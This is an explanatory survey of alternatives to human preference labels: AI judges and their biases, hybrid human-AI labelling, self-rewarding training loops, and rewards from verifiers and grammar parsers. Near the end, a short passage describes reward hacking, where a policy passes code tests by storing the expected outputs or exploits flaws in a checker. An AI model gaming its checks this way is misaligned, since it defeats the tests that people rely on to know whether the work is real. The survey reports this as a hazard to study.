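In September 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67. The AI estimate covers two calls to GPT-4, one for each order of the answers, with 830 tokens of input and 61 tokens of written reasoning per call. The human estimate is Google Cloud's price for having people read 304 words. Neither includes setup costs, and expert labellers would charge more.

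*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar cost range for human labelling, $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, with each pair taking ten seconds to five minutes.

An AI label also carries less information than a human one if it is less accurate. Lee and colleagues' judge agreed with people on 78% of summary pairs and 69% of helpfulness pairs. If errors are independent, it takes about three AI labels at 78% accuracy to equal one human label, and about seven at 69%. Matching one human label therefore costs $0.19 or $0.41 in AI labels, which shrinks the saving from elevenfold to 3.5-fold or 1.6-fold. These estimates are rough because the prices are for GPT-4, the accuracies are for PaLM 2, and a judge's errors are not independent.

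The cost of human labels may not be the main obstacle for a small team, since 500 comparisons at $0.67 each cost $335. The savings from using an AI judge become substantial at 50,000 comparisons, which cost $33,500 with human labellers and $3,000 with the judge.

A team can also run a downloaded judge on its own GPU. A 14-billion-parameter judge takes 28 GB of memory at two bytes per parameter. Reading 50,000 pairs in both orders, at about 890 tokens per reading, would take a little over two hours on a GPU sustaining 0.3 petaflop/s, and longer if the judge also writes out its reasoning. The judge can finish before training starts, so the two don't have to share memory.

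Direct scoring is harder to fit in memory. The RLOO setup on one 80 GB processor left about 31 GB for activations, and the judge would fill nearly all of that unless the software moved models in and out of memory. Paying for an outside judge avoids this, but at GPT-4's 2023 price, reading 830 tokens per rollout would have cost about 2.5 cents, or $250 for 10,000 rollouts and about $7,600 for the 307,200 rollouts in Li and colleagues' recipe.

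*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trade-off. Strong judges that reason before answering handle unfamiliar answers better than reward models do, but they need much more compute. As the title suggests, a reward model can score most answers, with the judge used only when the reward model is uncertain.

### Position, length and familiar writing

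Position bias is the easiest error to measure. Lee and colleagues showed the judge each pair of summaries in both orders and counted how often it chose the same position twice, which means it chose a different summary each time.

| Judge | Same position chosen twice | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large | 18% | 78.0% |
| PaLM 2 Small | 21% | 73.8% |
| PaLM 2 Extra Small | 56% | 62.7% |

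When swapping the two summaries changed the verdict, the largest model had nearly always chosen whichever came first, and the two smaller ones whichever came second. Averaging over both orders removes a constant preference for one position, but it can't recover a judgement the model never made. If the smallest judge's labels were no better than coin flips on the 56% of pairs where its verdict changed, it must have been right on about 79% of the rest. Discarding pairs whose verdict depends on the order may therefore make a weak judge usable, although the remaining pairs are probably the easy ones. It won't help if the judge is no better than chance, as Galatolo and Beloucif's smallest was.

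The influence of length is harder to correct because it also affects people, though less than it affected GPT-4 in Rafailov and colleagues' tests. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the summaries became about a fifth longer whether the labels came from people or the judge, and correcting for length removed more than half of each model's lead.

Judges may also favour answers that resemble their own writing. A model gives high probability to text in its own style, which can raise its rating of that text. This bias should mostly cancel out when both answers come from the same policy. It matters more when a dataset mixes answers from many models, or when a judge compares a policy trained on its own labels with one trained on human labels.

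Small changes to the instructions also alter the verdicts. Adding eight worked examples to the prompt for summaries lowered agreement with people from 77.4% to 69.8%. Sampling 16 written explanations and averaging the results lowered agreement by 2 to 5 points. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* describes judges as hard to calibrate and sensitive to their scoring criteria, and proposes learning how to combine several judges with different criteria.

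The judge's prompt can affect the finished policy. Lee and colleagues trained two summarisers on labels from the same judge, using a different prompt for each. With the better prompt, the judge's labels matched people's on 78.0% of pairs, compared with 76.1% for the other prompt. People preferred the summaries from the policy trained with the better prompt 59% of the time, or 55% after correcting for length. A team should test its prompt on some human comparisons before labelling thousands of pairs.

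### Whose preferences the judge passes on

A deeper objection is that even a judge without these biases has to rely on its training to interpret a principle such as "choose the more polite letter", which doesn't define politeness. Its developers chose that training without input from people with other customs. Lee and colleagues warn that RLAIF can transfer a judge's biases to the policy and amplify them. They recommend treating labels from trained human experts as the standard in medicine, law and employment.

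The objection is stronger when people disagree for good reasons. According to a talk at ICML, a machine-learning conference, annotators often disagree because they hold different views, not because some of them make mistakes. If some of a team's users prefer formal letters and others prefer friendly ones, comparisons from a varied group of users would reveal the split, but a judge that always picks the formal letter would hide it.

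Defenders reply that human labelling doesn't avoid the problem. OpenAI's contractors also followed a company's instructions, and nobody can read tens of thousands of their labels and say what values they add up to. Bai and colleagues argue that anyone who trains an assistant chooses principles, even if the principles stay hidden, and that a short written list is easier to inspect. The list is also easier to change. Anthropic's older human labels still favoured evasive answers after the company had decided it didn't want them, whereas changing the principles only requires running the judge again. Bai and colleagues admit that they chose their principles ad hoc, and say that a wider group should write future ones.

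Defenders can also point to how often judges agree with people. Lee and colleagues' judge agreed with people 78% of the time on summaries, slightly above the 73% to 77% at which human labellers agreed with each other. But it was tested only on pairs where a person had been highly confident, which makes the comparison too favourable to the judge. On dialogue, without that filter, its best prompts reached 69% agreement for helpfulness and 72% for harmlessness.

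High average agreement can also hide consistent disagreement with a minority. If a community supplies 10% of the comparisons and the judge gets every one of them wrong, its overall agreement can still reach 90%. To learn whether a judge suits that community, a team has to test it on that community's labels alone.

### Human labels that guide the judge

Lee and colleagues also tried training a reward model on human and AI labels together. The resulting policy was no better than one trained on the human labels alone. They already had a full set of human labels, so the AI labels added little. Combining the two makes more sense when human labels are scarce and people can use them to guide or correct the judge.

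Liu and colleagues used human labels as guidance on a large scale. They collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, most with answers written by language models, and kept 26 million to train a family of reward models. People verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, under 2% of the final set. At the team's reported pace of 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for nine months, the number was probably nearer 100,000.

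The first stage ran for eight rounds. In each round, annotators checked a set of "gold" pairs, and the software tested the current reward model on them. For each gold pair the reward model got wrong, the software retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. It retrieved fewer when the model was right and confident. The number was 8(1 − p), rounded up, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer, so the software retrieved four new pairs when p was 0.6 and one when p was 0.9. Several language models then labelled the new pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples in their prompts.

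The second stage needed no more human work. Liu and colleagues trained one reward model on the gold pairs alone, then used it, the best model from the first stage and the AI judges to decide which of the remaining labels to keep. People who checked samples of these decisions agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models had kept and 92% of those the models had reversed.

Human guidance clearly improved the results. After eight rounds, a reward model trained on pairs filtered with human guidance had an average benchmark score of 79.0, compared with 74.2 with filtering by the AI judges and a reward model alone. When Liu and colleagues also reversed labels that appeared to be wrong, the scores were 83.0 with human guidance and 74.5 without it. Training on unfiltered data gave a score of 72.2.

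The people behind these gains did more than simple labelling. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points. Giving annotators a language model's notes on what a good answer needed increased the gain to 1.1 points, and giving them search engines, language models and detailed rules for checking answers increased it to 3.2. A team that replaces its AI judge with hurried volunteers shouldn't expect the same benefit.

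Liu and colleagues also measured how often different labelling methods reproduced their gold labels:

| Labelling method | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI judges with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar gold examples | 93% | 84% |

People made the gold labels with AI tools, so judging methods against those labels favours ones that combine people and AI. The annotators also prioritised objective questions with little controversy and discarded pairs they couldn't decide. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may not capture minority preferences. More than 95% of the pairs were in English, so the method does little for a team that mainly lacks data from its own community.

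Newer judges may need less guidance. Liu and colleagues lacked the resources to run automatic curation at scale with the strongest reasoning models of the time, so their results don't show how well the best judges could do without it.

### Sending only some pairs to people

In another approach, the judge labels every pair and people correct the labels most likely to be wrong. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) finds those labels by training a reward model on the judge's choices. For each pair, it then subtracts the rejected answer's score from the preferred answer's.

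A large positive gap means the label fits the patterns in the rest of the data, so the software keeps it. A large negative gap suggests the judge chose the wrong answer, so the software reverses the label. People check the pairs in between, starting with the most negative gaps. For example, if the region of reliable labels begins at a gap of +3, the software reverses labels with gaps below −3 and people start at −3. The reward model then trains on the corrected set, and the process repeats.

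On HH-RLHF and OpenAI's summaries, this method matched the quality of full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human work. Models trained with DPO on the corrected data did better than models trained on all the human labels. But 6% to 7% of OpenAI's 92,000 summary comparisons is about 6,000 labels, far more than the team with 400 pairs has.

The method can also miss errors that the judge makes consistently. If the judge always prefers the longer letter, the reward model will learn to do so too. The wrong labels will then have large positive gaps, so they will look reliable and few will be checked. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues do ask people to review a sample of the apparently reliable labels, but it is less than 0.1% of the data, or under 50 pairs out of 50,000. That sample would reveal a badly mistaken judge but could miss a moderate bias.

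Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, decide in advance whether a human or an AI should label each pair of responses. They collected 10,000 examples with both human and AI labels, trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform if trained on a given mixture of the two, and used it to pick the mixture with the best predicted performance. Reward models trained on the chosen mixtures did better than those trained on either kind of label alone, and the approach also worked in simulations on three other datasets. They found that human labels helped most on prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderately complex requests. A small team couldn't afford to collect 10,000 double-labelled examples, but it could use this finding to choose which prompts its people should label.

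A set of only 400 human labels may be more useful for measuring the judge's errors than for correcting them one by one. ABC-Align's correction, which compares human and automatic labels on the same pairs, also works with an AI judge. It should be more reliable with a judge than with a probe, because the judge wasn't trained on those 400 pairs.

### When the same judge trains and grades

An AI judge that labels training pairs can also compare finished models. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how AI judges spread from one use to the other. Using the same judge for both makes the evaluation circular. If the judge overrates letters with long apologies, training on its labels will produce such letters, and the model's win rate under that judge will rise even if every user finds the letters worse.

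Using a different judge is a better test, but models trained on similar text and feedback can share preferences. AI judges and people can disagree even about which model is better, as GPT-4 and human raters did when comparing Rafailov and colleagues' DPO and PPO summaries.

Both of the early RLAIF experiments removed human labels from training but still used thousands to check the results. Bai and colleagues collected more than 18,000 crowdworker comparisons. Lee and colleagues used a language model to help choose among four versions of each policy, but had three people rate each of about 2,000 sets of answers from the finished models.

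The team with 500 comparisons could divide them in the same way, using 100 to test the judge before training. If the judge agreed with people on 75 of those, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 66% to 83%, which is enough to rule out chance-level agreement. The team could use the other 400 to compare the finished policy with the model it started from, which would give an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 57%. People would have to make those comparisons after training, since they need to read the new policy's answers.

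This plan needs no human labels for training, but it still depends on outside supervision. The judge's verdicts reflect the text, instructions and feedback that its developer chose. A hosted judge can also change without notice, so Lee and colleagues warn that others may not be able to reproduce their labels exactly. Downloading a judge prevents such changes, but the team still relies on preferences that someone else trained into it.

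## Letting the model produce and judge its own training pairs

In self-rewarding training, the policy writes both answers in a preference pair and scores them itself, without a separate judge. The labels can therefore reflect only the policy's existing ability to identify good answers.

### One round of self-rewarding

Yuan, Pang and colleagues built the loop on Meta's Llama 2 70B in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). After supervised training, the policy writes four answers to each new prompt. It then scores each answer out of 5 using a marking scheme that gives one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Scores vary between attempts, so the policy scores each answer three times and the software averages the results.

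Suppose four letters to the professor receive average scores of 4.3, 3.7, 3.7 and 2.0. The software pairs the 4.3 letter with the 2.0 letter and discards the other two. If all four had tied, it would have discarded the prompt. The policy trains on the pairs with DPO, and the updated policy writes and scores the answers for the next round.

Yuan and colleagues ran two such rounds, with 3,964 pairs in the first and 6,942 in the second:

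| | Before DPO | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings, as a judge | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Answer length, relative to the start | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

The win rates come from GPT-4's judgments and aren't corrected for length, so longer answers probably account for some of the gain. The researchers also preferred the later models in a blind comparison, but they were the only raters and the comparison covered only 50 prompts.

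The result in the second row attracted interest because the policy became a slightly better judge without any new judging examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest that judging is an instruction-following task, so a policy that follows instructions better also judges better. But the loop added only 3 points of agreement. Training on judging examples checked against human rankings had already raised it from 65.1% to 78.7%.

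The rejected answers were necessary to improve on the supervised model. When Yuan and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model on 11,254 of its own answers with perfect scores, it won 29% of comparisons with the supervised model and lost 30%. The supervised model's agreement with human rankings also depended on the marking scheme. It was 65.1% with a scheme that added up points, but 26.6% with one that described five grades of quality.

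### The outside inputs

The policy labels all the new pairs itself, but the loop still depends on people and other models. Yuan and colleagues started with 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public dataset. They also needed 1,630 judging examples, which they generated with the supervised model, keeping only those whose scores ranked the answers in the same order as Open Assistant's human rankings.

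The new prompts came from Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had trained with more than a million human annotations. Anthropic's Claude 2 compared the policy's answers every 200 steps to help decide when to stop training.

When Yuan and colleagues left out the judging examples, the policy still improved, but much less than with them. It often failed to follow the scoring format or gave nearly every response a 4. Most pairs tied, and the two rounds produced only 541 and 429 usable pairs.

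Later work has often used a stronger model to supply these examples. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) took judging examples from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 to build a self-rewarding baseline. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) took its judging examples from GPT-4o. The policy then learns to judge partly by imitating an outside judge, even though that judge never receives the new pairs.

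### Other sources of the signal

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), from January 2024, needs no judge because it pairs a human-written answer with the policy's own answer to the same prompt and always treats the human one as preferred. Once the policy writes as well as the people did, these labels no longer show which answer is better. SPIN also needs a human-written answer for every prompt, which usually costs more than a comparison. Wang and colleagues ran SPIN for four rounds on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Its best length-corrected win rate was 8.9%, compared with 8.7% at the start, while self-rewarding reached 19.9%. SPIN was only a baseline in their study, so more careful tuning might have improved its result.

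*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gets its scores from DPO itself. After DPO training, β times an answer's log-ratio can serve as its score, called the implicit reward. In the paper's method, DICE, the policy writes several answers to a prompt, and the answers with the highest and lowest implicit rewards become a new pair. Kim and colleagues used the same signal to extend their seed set of human labels. The signal suits small models because the policy doesn't have to follow a grading rubric or write a judgement. However, it can only extend what the policy learned from the original preference pairs.

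Implicit Preference Optimization, which Garg and colleagues proposed in 2025, scores an answer by the probability that the policy's next token is "yes" when the policy is prompted to say whether the answer is good. (Identity preference optimisation is a different method with the same initials.) If that probability is 81% for the polite letter and 64% for the rude one, the polite letter becomes the preferred answer. These probabilities almost never tie, so the method can rank answers even when the policy would give them all a 4.

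Another approach gets the preference label from the prompt. For example, the policy writes one letter after an instruction to be polite and another after an instruction to be rude, and the software marks the first as preferred without comparing them. Yang and colleagues introduced this method, reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation, in 2023. It works only for qualities that an instruction can add or remove, and the label is wrong whenever the policy ignores the instruction.

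Self-Alignment Optimization (SAO) also has the model write the prompts. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data*, gave a model short descriptions of imaginary people, called personas, and asked it to write one question as each person. The model then wrote two answers to each question, chose the better one, and trained on the resulting pairs with SimPO. Using personas reduced the share of repeated questions from 45.7% to 0.7%.

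The "fully self-synthetic" label describes SAO's training set, but the personas came from Persona Hub, which other researchers had built from web data, and the starting models were chat models that Google and Meta had already aligned. The table shows what each method needed from outside. Gains are in percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length unless marked.

| Method | Starting model | Main outside inputs | Gain |
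|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | Llama 2, 70 billion | 3,200 human answers, 1,630 judging examples, prompts from Llama 2-Chat, Claude 2 for stopping | 10.5, uncorrected |
| SPIN, as Wang and colleagues ran it | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | a reference answer for every prompt | 0.2 |
| DICE | Zephyr, 7 billion, after DPO | about 10,000 of the original preference pairs | 8.0 |
| DICE | Llama 3, 8 billion, after DPO | the same | 9.4 |
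| SAO | Gemma 2 chat model, 9 billion | personas | 18.1 |
| SAO | Llama 3 chat model, 8 billion | personas | 10.4 |

The gains can't be used to rank the methods, because the starting models differ so much. SAO needs the fewest inputs because it starts from models already trained on the most human feedback.

### Improving without new information

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) argues that training a model on its own output can improve it by making its existing knowledge easier to reach, a process the paper calls sharpening. The paper accepts that this training adds no new information about the world. By the data-processing inequality, a result in information theory, no amount of processing can.

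Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Suppose a model starts a letter with "Dear" 60% of the time, split evenly among ten different letters, so each has a 6% probability. The other 40% of the time it starts with "I", and nine times out of ten it then writes the same letter, which therefore has a 36% probability. Always choosing the most probable next word leads to "Dear" and one of the 6% letters. But if the model writes five letters by sampling from these probabilities, there is an 89% chance that the 36% letter is among them, and it can be identified because the model gives it the highest probability. Training the model on letters selected this way makes it more likely to write them at the first attempt.

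Training a model on pairs it produces and judges itself improves the model if the probability it gives an answer reflects the answer's quality. Huang, Block and colleagues tested this assumption on mathematics, logic and science questions by sampling up to 50 answers and keeping the most probable one. This always beat picking an answer at random. On every dataset, it also beat choosing the most probable word at each step for at least one model. Most of the benefit came from the first 10 or 20 samples.

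The researchers then used LoRA to fine-tune two models on the selected answers. Accuracy on competition mathematics problems rose by 19% in relative terms for Phi-3.5-Mini and by 9% for Mistral 7B, compared with word-by-word selection by the original model. On easier school mathematics, Phi-3.5-Mini gained only 2%. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose combinations of model and task that had looked promising and reported the best point in each training run.

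Sharpening depends on the model already writing the best answer reasonably often. If the most probable answer to a prompt has a probability of 1%, the model has to write about 100 answers, on average, to produce it once. If the probability is 0.01%, it has to write about 10,000. Huang, Block and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed by any method that only samples and scores answers is proportional to this average. Methods that deliberately explore, such as XPO, can need fewer samples when the model has a suitable mathematical structure.

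By the same argument, self-rewarding did little for mathematics in Yuan and colleagues' experiment because the model had few good solutions to find. Over the two rounds, its score rose from 3.8 to 4.2 out of 10 on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, and from 8.6 to 9.1 on the other categories. Yuan and colleagues instead attribute the small gain in mathematics to seed prompts that contained little reasoning. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) responds to this weakness in mathematics by having the model judge each step of a solution instead of the whole.

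### What sharpening does to mistakes

When the reward is an answer's log-probability, the exact solution of the RLHF objective has a simple form. The new probability of each answer is proportional to

$$\pi(y|x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

With β at 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. A policy that writes the polite letter 60% of the time and the rude one 40% will write the polite one 69% of the time after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. If it starts at 40% polite, that share falls to 31%, 16% and then 4%. The procedure strengthens whichever answer was more likely at the start, regardless of which one people prefer.

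Log-probability can therefore be a poor guide to which answer is correct. Huang, Block and colleagues found that choosing the most probable answer from a larger set of samples sometimes lowered accuracy. This happened partly because the probabilities from weak models, such as the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, didn't reliably track correctness. It also happened because every extra token lowers an answer's probability, so the rule favoured short answers that skipped the reasoning. Dividing the log-probability by the answer's length generally gave larger gains, as did taking the most common final answer.

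### The 2026 guarantees and their assumptions

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, extended the theory from one round to many. Their reward is again the policy's own log-probability, recalculated after each round. They count a prompt as a failure if the final policy isn't confident in its own most probable answer, meaning that it gives that answer a probability of at most 1 − δ. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the share of failures after T rounds with n pairs each is at most

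$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}}+q^{\,T-1}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right)$$

Here q is $1/\sqrt{1+\sqrt{nc}}$, which is always below 1, and κ₀ measures the policy's initial uncertainty. It is the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of the policy's top answer, so a policy that gives its top answers a probability of 1% has a κ₀ of 100. The second term in the brackets shrinks quickly as T grows, so the effect of the initial uncertainty fades. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeating the loop can make up for a poor initial model when a single round could not.

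The proof needs three assumptions. The model must be able to represent the exact solution of the objective. In every round and on every prompt, the top answer must have a probability of at least c, and its log-probability must exceed the runner-up's by at least γ.

The assumption about c weakens the conclusion because it also applies to the starting policy. If every top answer has a probability of at least 0.01, κ₀ is at most 100. Each term in the brackets is then at most 10/√n after one round, and the first term stays at that value in later rounds. Within this bound, further rounds improve the guarantee by at most a factor of two.

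The numbers are also far from those of real text. If a policy gives each token in a 100-token answer a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003. With c at that value, γ = 1 and δ = 0.5, the bound stays above 100% until each round has about 150,000 pairs.

A more basic limit is that success means being confident in the top answer, so a policy that wrote the rude letter 99% of the time would count as a success. Fu and colleagues say that the early rounds make the policy consistent with itself and don't fit it to anyone's preferences. The guarantees also don't apply to Yuan and colleagues' loop, where the reward is a written score out of 5. They cover a simplified class of models in detail, but Fu and colleagues leave full Transformers, the networks behind current language models, to future work.

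### Why the loop stalls

DPO learns from the contrast between two answers, and self-rewarding gradually reduces that contrast. As the policy improves, its worst answer to a prompt improves along with its best. Over four rounds with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, Wang and colleagues found that the gap between GPT-4o-mini's scores for the preferred and rejected answers shrank to a ninth of its initial size. The model's internal representations of the two answers also became more alike.

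A DPO update raises the log-probability of one answer and lowers that of the other. If the two letters are near-paraphrases, the changes to the model's weights that would raise one are almost the same as those that would raise the other, so subtracting them leaves very little. Wang and colleagues proved that the size of this difference is at most

$$C\,\lVert h_w - h_l\rVert$$

where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the representations of the preferred and rejected answers and C is a constant for that pair. As the representations converge, the gradient goes to zero.

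Wang and colleagues' term for this, "collapse", is too strong for their results. Their self-rewarding baseline improved more slowly but didn't stop improving, with length-corrected win rates of 13.3%, 17.0%, 17.5% and 19.9% after its four rounds. The scoring scale may also explain some of the shrinking gap, since answers that already score near 5 have little room to differ.

Their remedy takes the two answers from different versions of the policy. For each prompt, the current policy and the original supervised model write seven answers each. The current policy scores them all, and its own best answer becomes the preferred one, while the worst answer from either model becomes the rejected one. A temporary copy of the policy trains on these pairs and writes seven more answers. If the best of these scores higher than the preferred answer, it replaces that answer. The policy then trains on the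 improved pairs, and the software discards the temporary copy.

| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Length-corrected win rate | Uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 8.7% | 6.0% |
| Self-rewarding, four rounds | 19.9% | 19.7% |
| With rejected answers from the original model, four rounds | 25.7% | 29.1% |
| With the temporary copy as well, two rounds | 27.9% | 29.4% |

Using the original model's answers accounts for most of the improvement and is also the simpler change. A team can store those answers or, with LoRA, generate them by switching the adapter off. The full method needs 21 answers per prompt, so 5,000 prompts require 105,000 answers a round, which would take nearly eight days on one GPU at Hydra-PPO's speed.

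### Longer answers and repeated errors

A self-rewarding loop feeds the judge's consistent mistakes back into the next round. If the policy overrates long letters, it learns to write longer ones, then picks the longest of those in the next round. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the model's answers more than doubled in length in two rounds. Log-probability rewards tend to push towards short answers instead.

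Chen and colleagues found the same bias in DPO's implicit reward. In the first set of pairs it produced, the preferred answer was on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected one. To correct this, they subtract a small penalty from the reward for each character. Suppose a letter of 1,500 characters has a reward of 2.0 and one of 900 characters has 1.6. With a penalty of 0.001 per character, their scores become 0.5 and 0.7, so the shorter letter is preferred. The software tries different penalties until the average difference in length is close to zero, which takes no extra training. In their data, the preferred answers ended up on average 21 characters shorter than the rejected ones.

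DICE also mixes some of the original preference pairs into every round, so that errors in the implicit reward don't gradually override people's choices. Chen and colleagues report that both measures were critical to their results. A team with 400 human pairs can reuse them this way with almost no extra effort.

Response length can greatly affect a loop's apparent progress. In Yin and colleagues' results, a second round of SAO raised the Gemma model's win rate from 74% to 86% before correcting for length, but only from 70% to 74% after.

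Self-training loops without rejected answers can make a model worse. Wang and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned the Llama model on the answers it had rated highest. Its length-corrected win rate rose from 8.7% to 9.6% after two rounds, then fell to 6.6% after four. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, some general skills declined even with preference pairs. Accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 57.5% to 53.1% over the two rounds.

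### How good the judge has to be

Yin and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters. For each judge, they trained the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on 10,000 pairs of its own answers that the judge had compared. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model then graded each trained model.

| Who labelled the pairs | Win rate | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.3% | 56.5% |
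| Random choice | 8.8% | not reported |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 34.4% | 58.4% |
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.5% | 71.5% |
| The Gemma model itself | 74.1% | 70.3% |

The researchers conclude that the Gemma model is a better judge for this purpose than GPT-4o. Correcting for length removes much of Gemma's lead and puts GPT-4o-mini slightly ahead. Still, Gemma did well without an outside judge. When Llama wrote the answers and Gemma judged them, the corrected win rate was 67.3%, so judging ability mattered more than the quality of the answers.

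Other results suggest that a policy should not judge itself if a better judge is available. Wang and colleagues replaced self-judgement with AutoJ, a model built for evaluation. The 6-billion-parameter version did about as well as the 8-billion-parameter policy judging itself, and the 13-billion-parameter version did clearly better.

Random labels made the Gemma model far worse than no training at all. In Galatolo and Beloucif's experiments, random labels were often harmless or even helpful, but those experiments used losses with a reference model and answers from existing datasets. SimPO has no reference model to keep the policy close to its starting point, so a team that isn't sure of its judge would be safer with DPO. However, Yin and colleagues got a win rate of 49.8% with DPO, compared with 74.0% with SimPO, though some of that difference may again be due to answer length.

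### Small models

Most teams can afford to train only small models, and the results for these are mixed. After SAO, the length-corrected win rate of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model rose from 38.1% to 46.2%, but the win rate of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 chat model fell from 21.9% to 20.1%, a drop small enough to be chance. Wang and colleagues also tried a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, which went from 3.0% to 3.4% with either self-rewarding or their own method. In Huang, Block and colleagues' tests, the log-probabilities of a Llama model of that size were misleading. In all three studies, then, the model's feedback on its own answers was of little use.

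The Gemma result shows that model size isn't decisive. How well the model can already tell good answers from bad ones seems to matter more. A team can measure this before starting a loop by showing the model the 100 held-out comparisons, in both orders, and counting how often it agrees with people. Agreement on 60 of them would give a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 69%, which is too close to chance to justify starting the loop.

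If the model passes, one round is practical. SAO's uncorrected win rate stopped rising after 10,000 pairs. Generating the 20,000 answers for those pairs would take about 36 hours at Hydra-PPO's speed. If the model fails, the team can still train on its 400 pairs with DPO and use the implicit reward, as Kim and colleagues did with about 500 labels.

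## Rewards from automatic checkers, parsers and agreement between answers

A model can't usefully judge its own answers if it can't tell the good ones from the bad. For some tasks, an ordinary program can check them instead. Researchers call such a program a verifier, and they call training on its results reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

### What a program can check

To score a maths problem, the software finds the final answer, which the model has to put in a marked box, and compares it with a reference answer. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. An algorithm such as GRPO then trains the policy on these rewards, with no preference pairs and no reward model. Other tasks need different checks:

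| Task | What the program does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problem | compares the final answer with the right one | a reference answer for each problem |
| Programming | runs the code | tests for each problem |
| Formal proof | checks every step | a statement in a formal language |
| Indefinite integral | evaluates the proposed solution at sample points | only the problem |
| Grammar | tries to parse each sentence | a parser for the language |

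These tasks suit RLVR because checking an answer is much easier than finding one. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) notes that a mathematician may need years to find a proof that a proof checker can confirm in seconds. It adds that a learned reward model can become less reliable as the policy improves, while a compiler does not.

A letter to a professor has no reference answer, since thousands of different letters would do. A program can confirm that the letter is under 200 words and proposes a new deadline, but a rude letter can pass both checks, so training a policy on them alone would not reward politeness.

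Checkers for maths and code have gaps too. If a problem's tests cover three inputs, a program that stores the three expected outputs will pass. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in verifiers, points out that a policy can exploit a flaw only if its answers sometimes trigger it. In one experiment it describes, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters resisted exploiting flaws even after priming, unlike Qwen models of similar size.

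### A grammar parser in place of human labels

Many languages with almost no preference data have a dependency parser, a program that works out how the words in a sentence relate. In *SAGA*, Fakharzadehjahromy, Wiman and colleagues (2026) used parsers to label preference pairs in Danish, Icelandic and Norwegian. This takes no new human labels, though the parsers draw on decades of work by linguists.

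In Icelandic, the software gives a 1.3-billion-parameter model the first four to six tokens of a sentence and samples 16 continuations. A parser called Greynir, which rejects errors of case and agreement, then reads each one. A continuation in which no sentence parses scores −1. Any other continuation scores

$$0.8\,(0.5 + 0.5\,c\,s) + 0.2\,m$$

where c is the share of its sentences that parse, s is the parser's quality score on a scale from 0 to 1, and m measures how varied the vocabulary is.

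Suppose s is 0.6 and m is 0.9. A continuation whose only sentence parses scores 0.82, and one with a good sentence and a bad one scores 0.70. The highest-scoring continuation becomes the preferred answer. The rejected answer scores about two standard deviations below the average, which avoids using complete gibberish. The software discards pairs whose scores differ by less than 0.15, such as 0.82 and 0.70, because a small parser error could reverse their order. The model then trains on the remaining pairs with DPO and LoRA adapters.

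| | Danish | Icelandic | Norwegian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with the parser used in training, one round | 69.0% → 87.3% | 70.4% → 88.7% | 66.5% → 94.5% |
| Success with a second parser | 86.0% → 99.0% (two rounds) | 75.8% → 80.3% | 89.0% → 97.5% |
| Native speakers preferring SAGA, without ties | 69% | 80% | 52% (another model) |

The 80% figure excludes ties and comes from 43 pairs of Icelandic continuations, each judged by three speakers. SAGA won 83 judgements, tied 25 and lost 21, so it won 64% of all judgements. The speakers rated its fluency half a point higher on a five-point scale but its grammar only 0.01 higher, so the result is good evidence that the text improved, but not that its grammar did.

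The evidence for better Icelandic grammar therefore depends on the second parser, Stanza. The model gained 4.5 points on Stanza, with a 95% confidence interval of about −1 to +10 on 400 test prompts. The average gain over three runs was 3.3 points. Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues also used Stanza to choose the score threshold and the number of training rounds, so it was not a fully independent test. When they tried five thresholds with an extra penalty in the loss, two of the five models did worse on Stanza than the original model.

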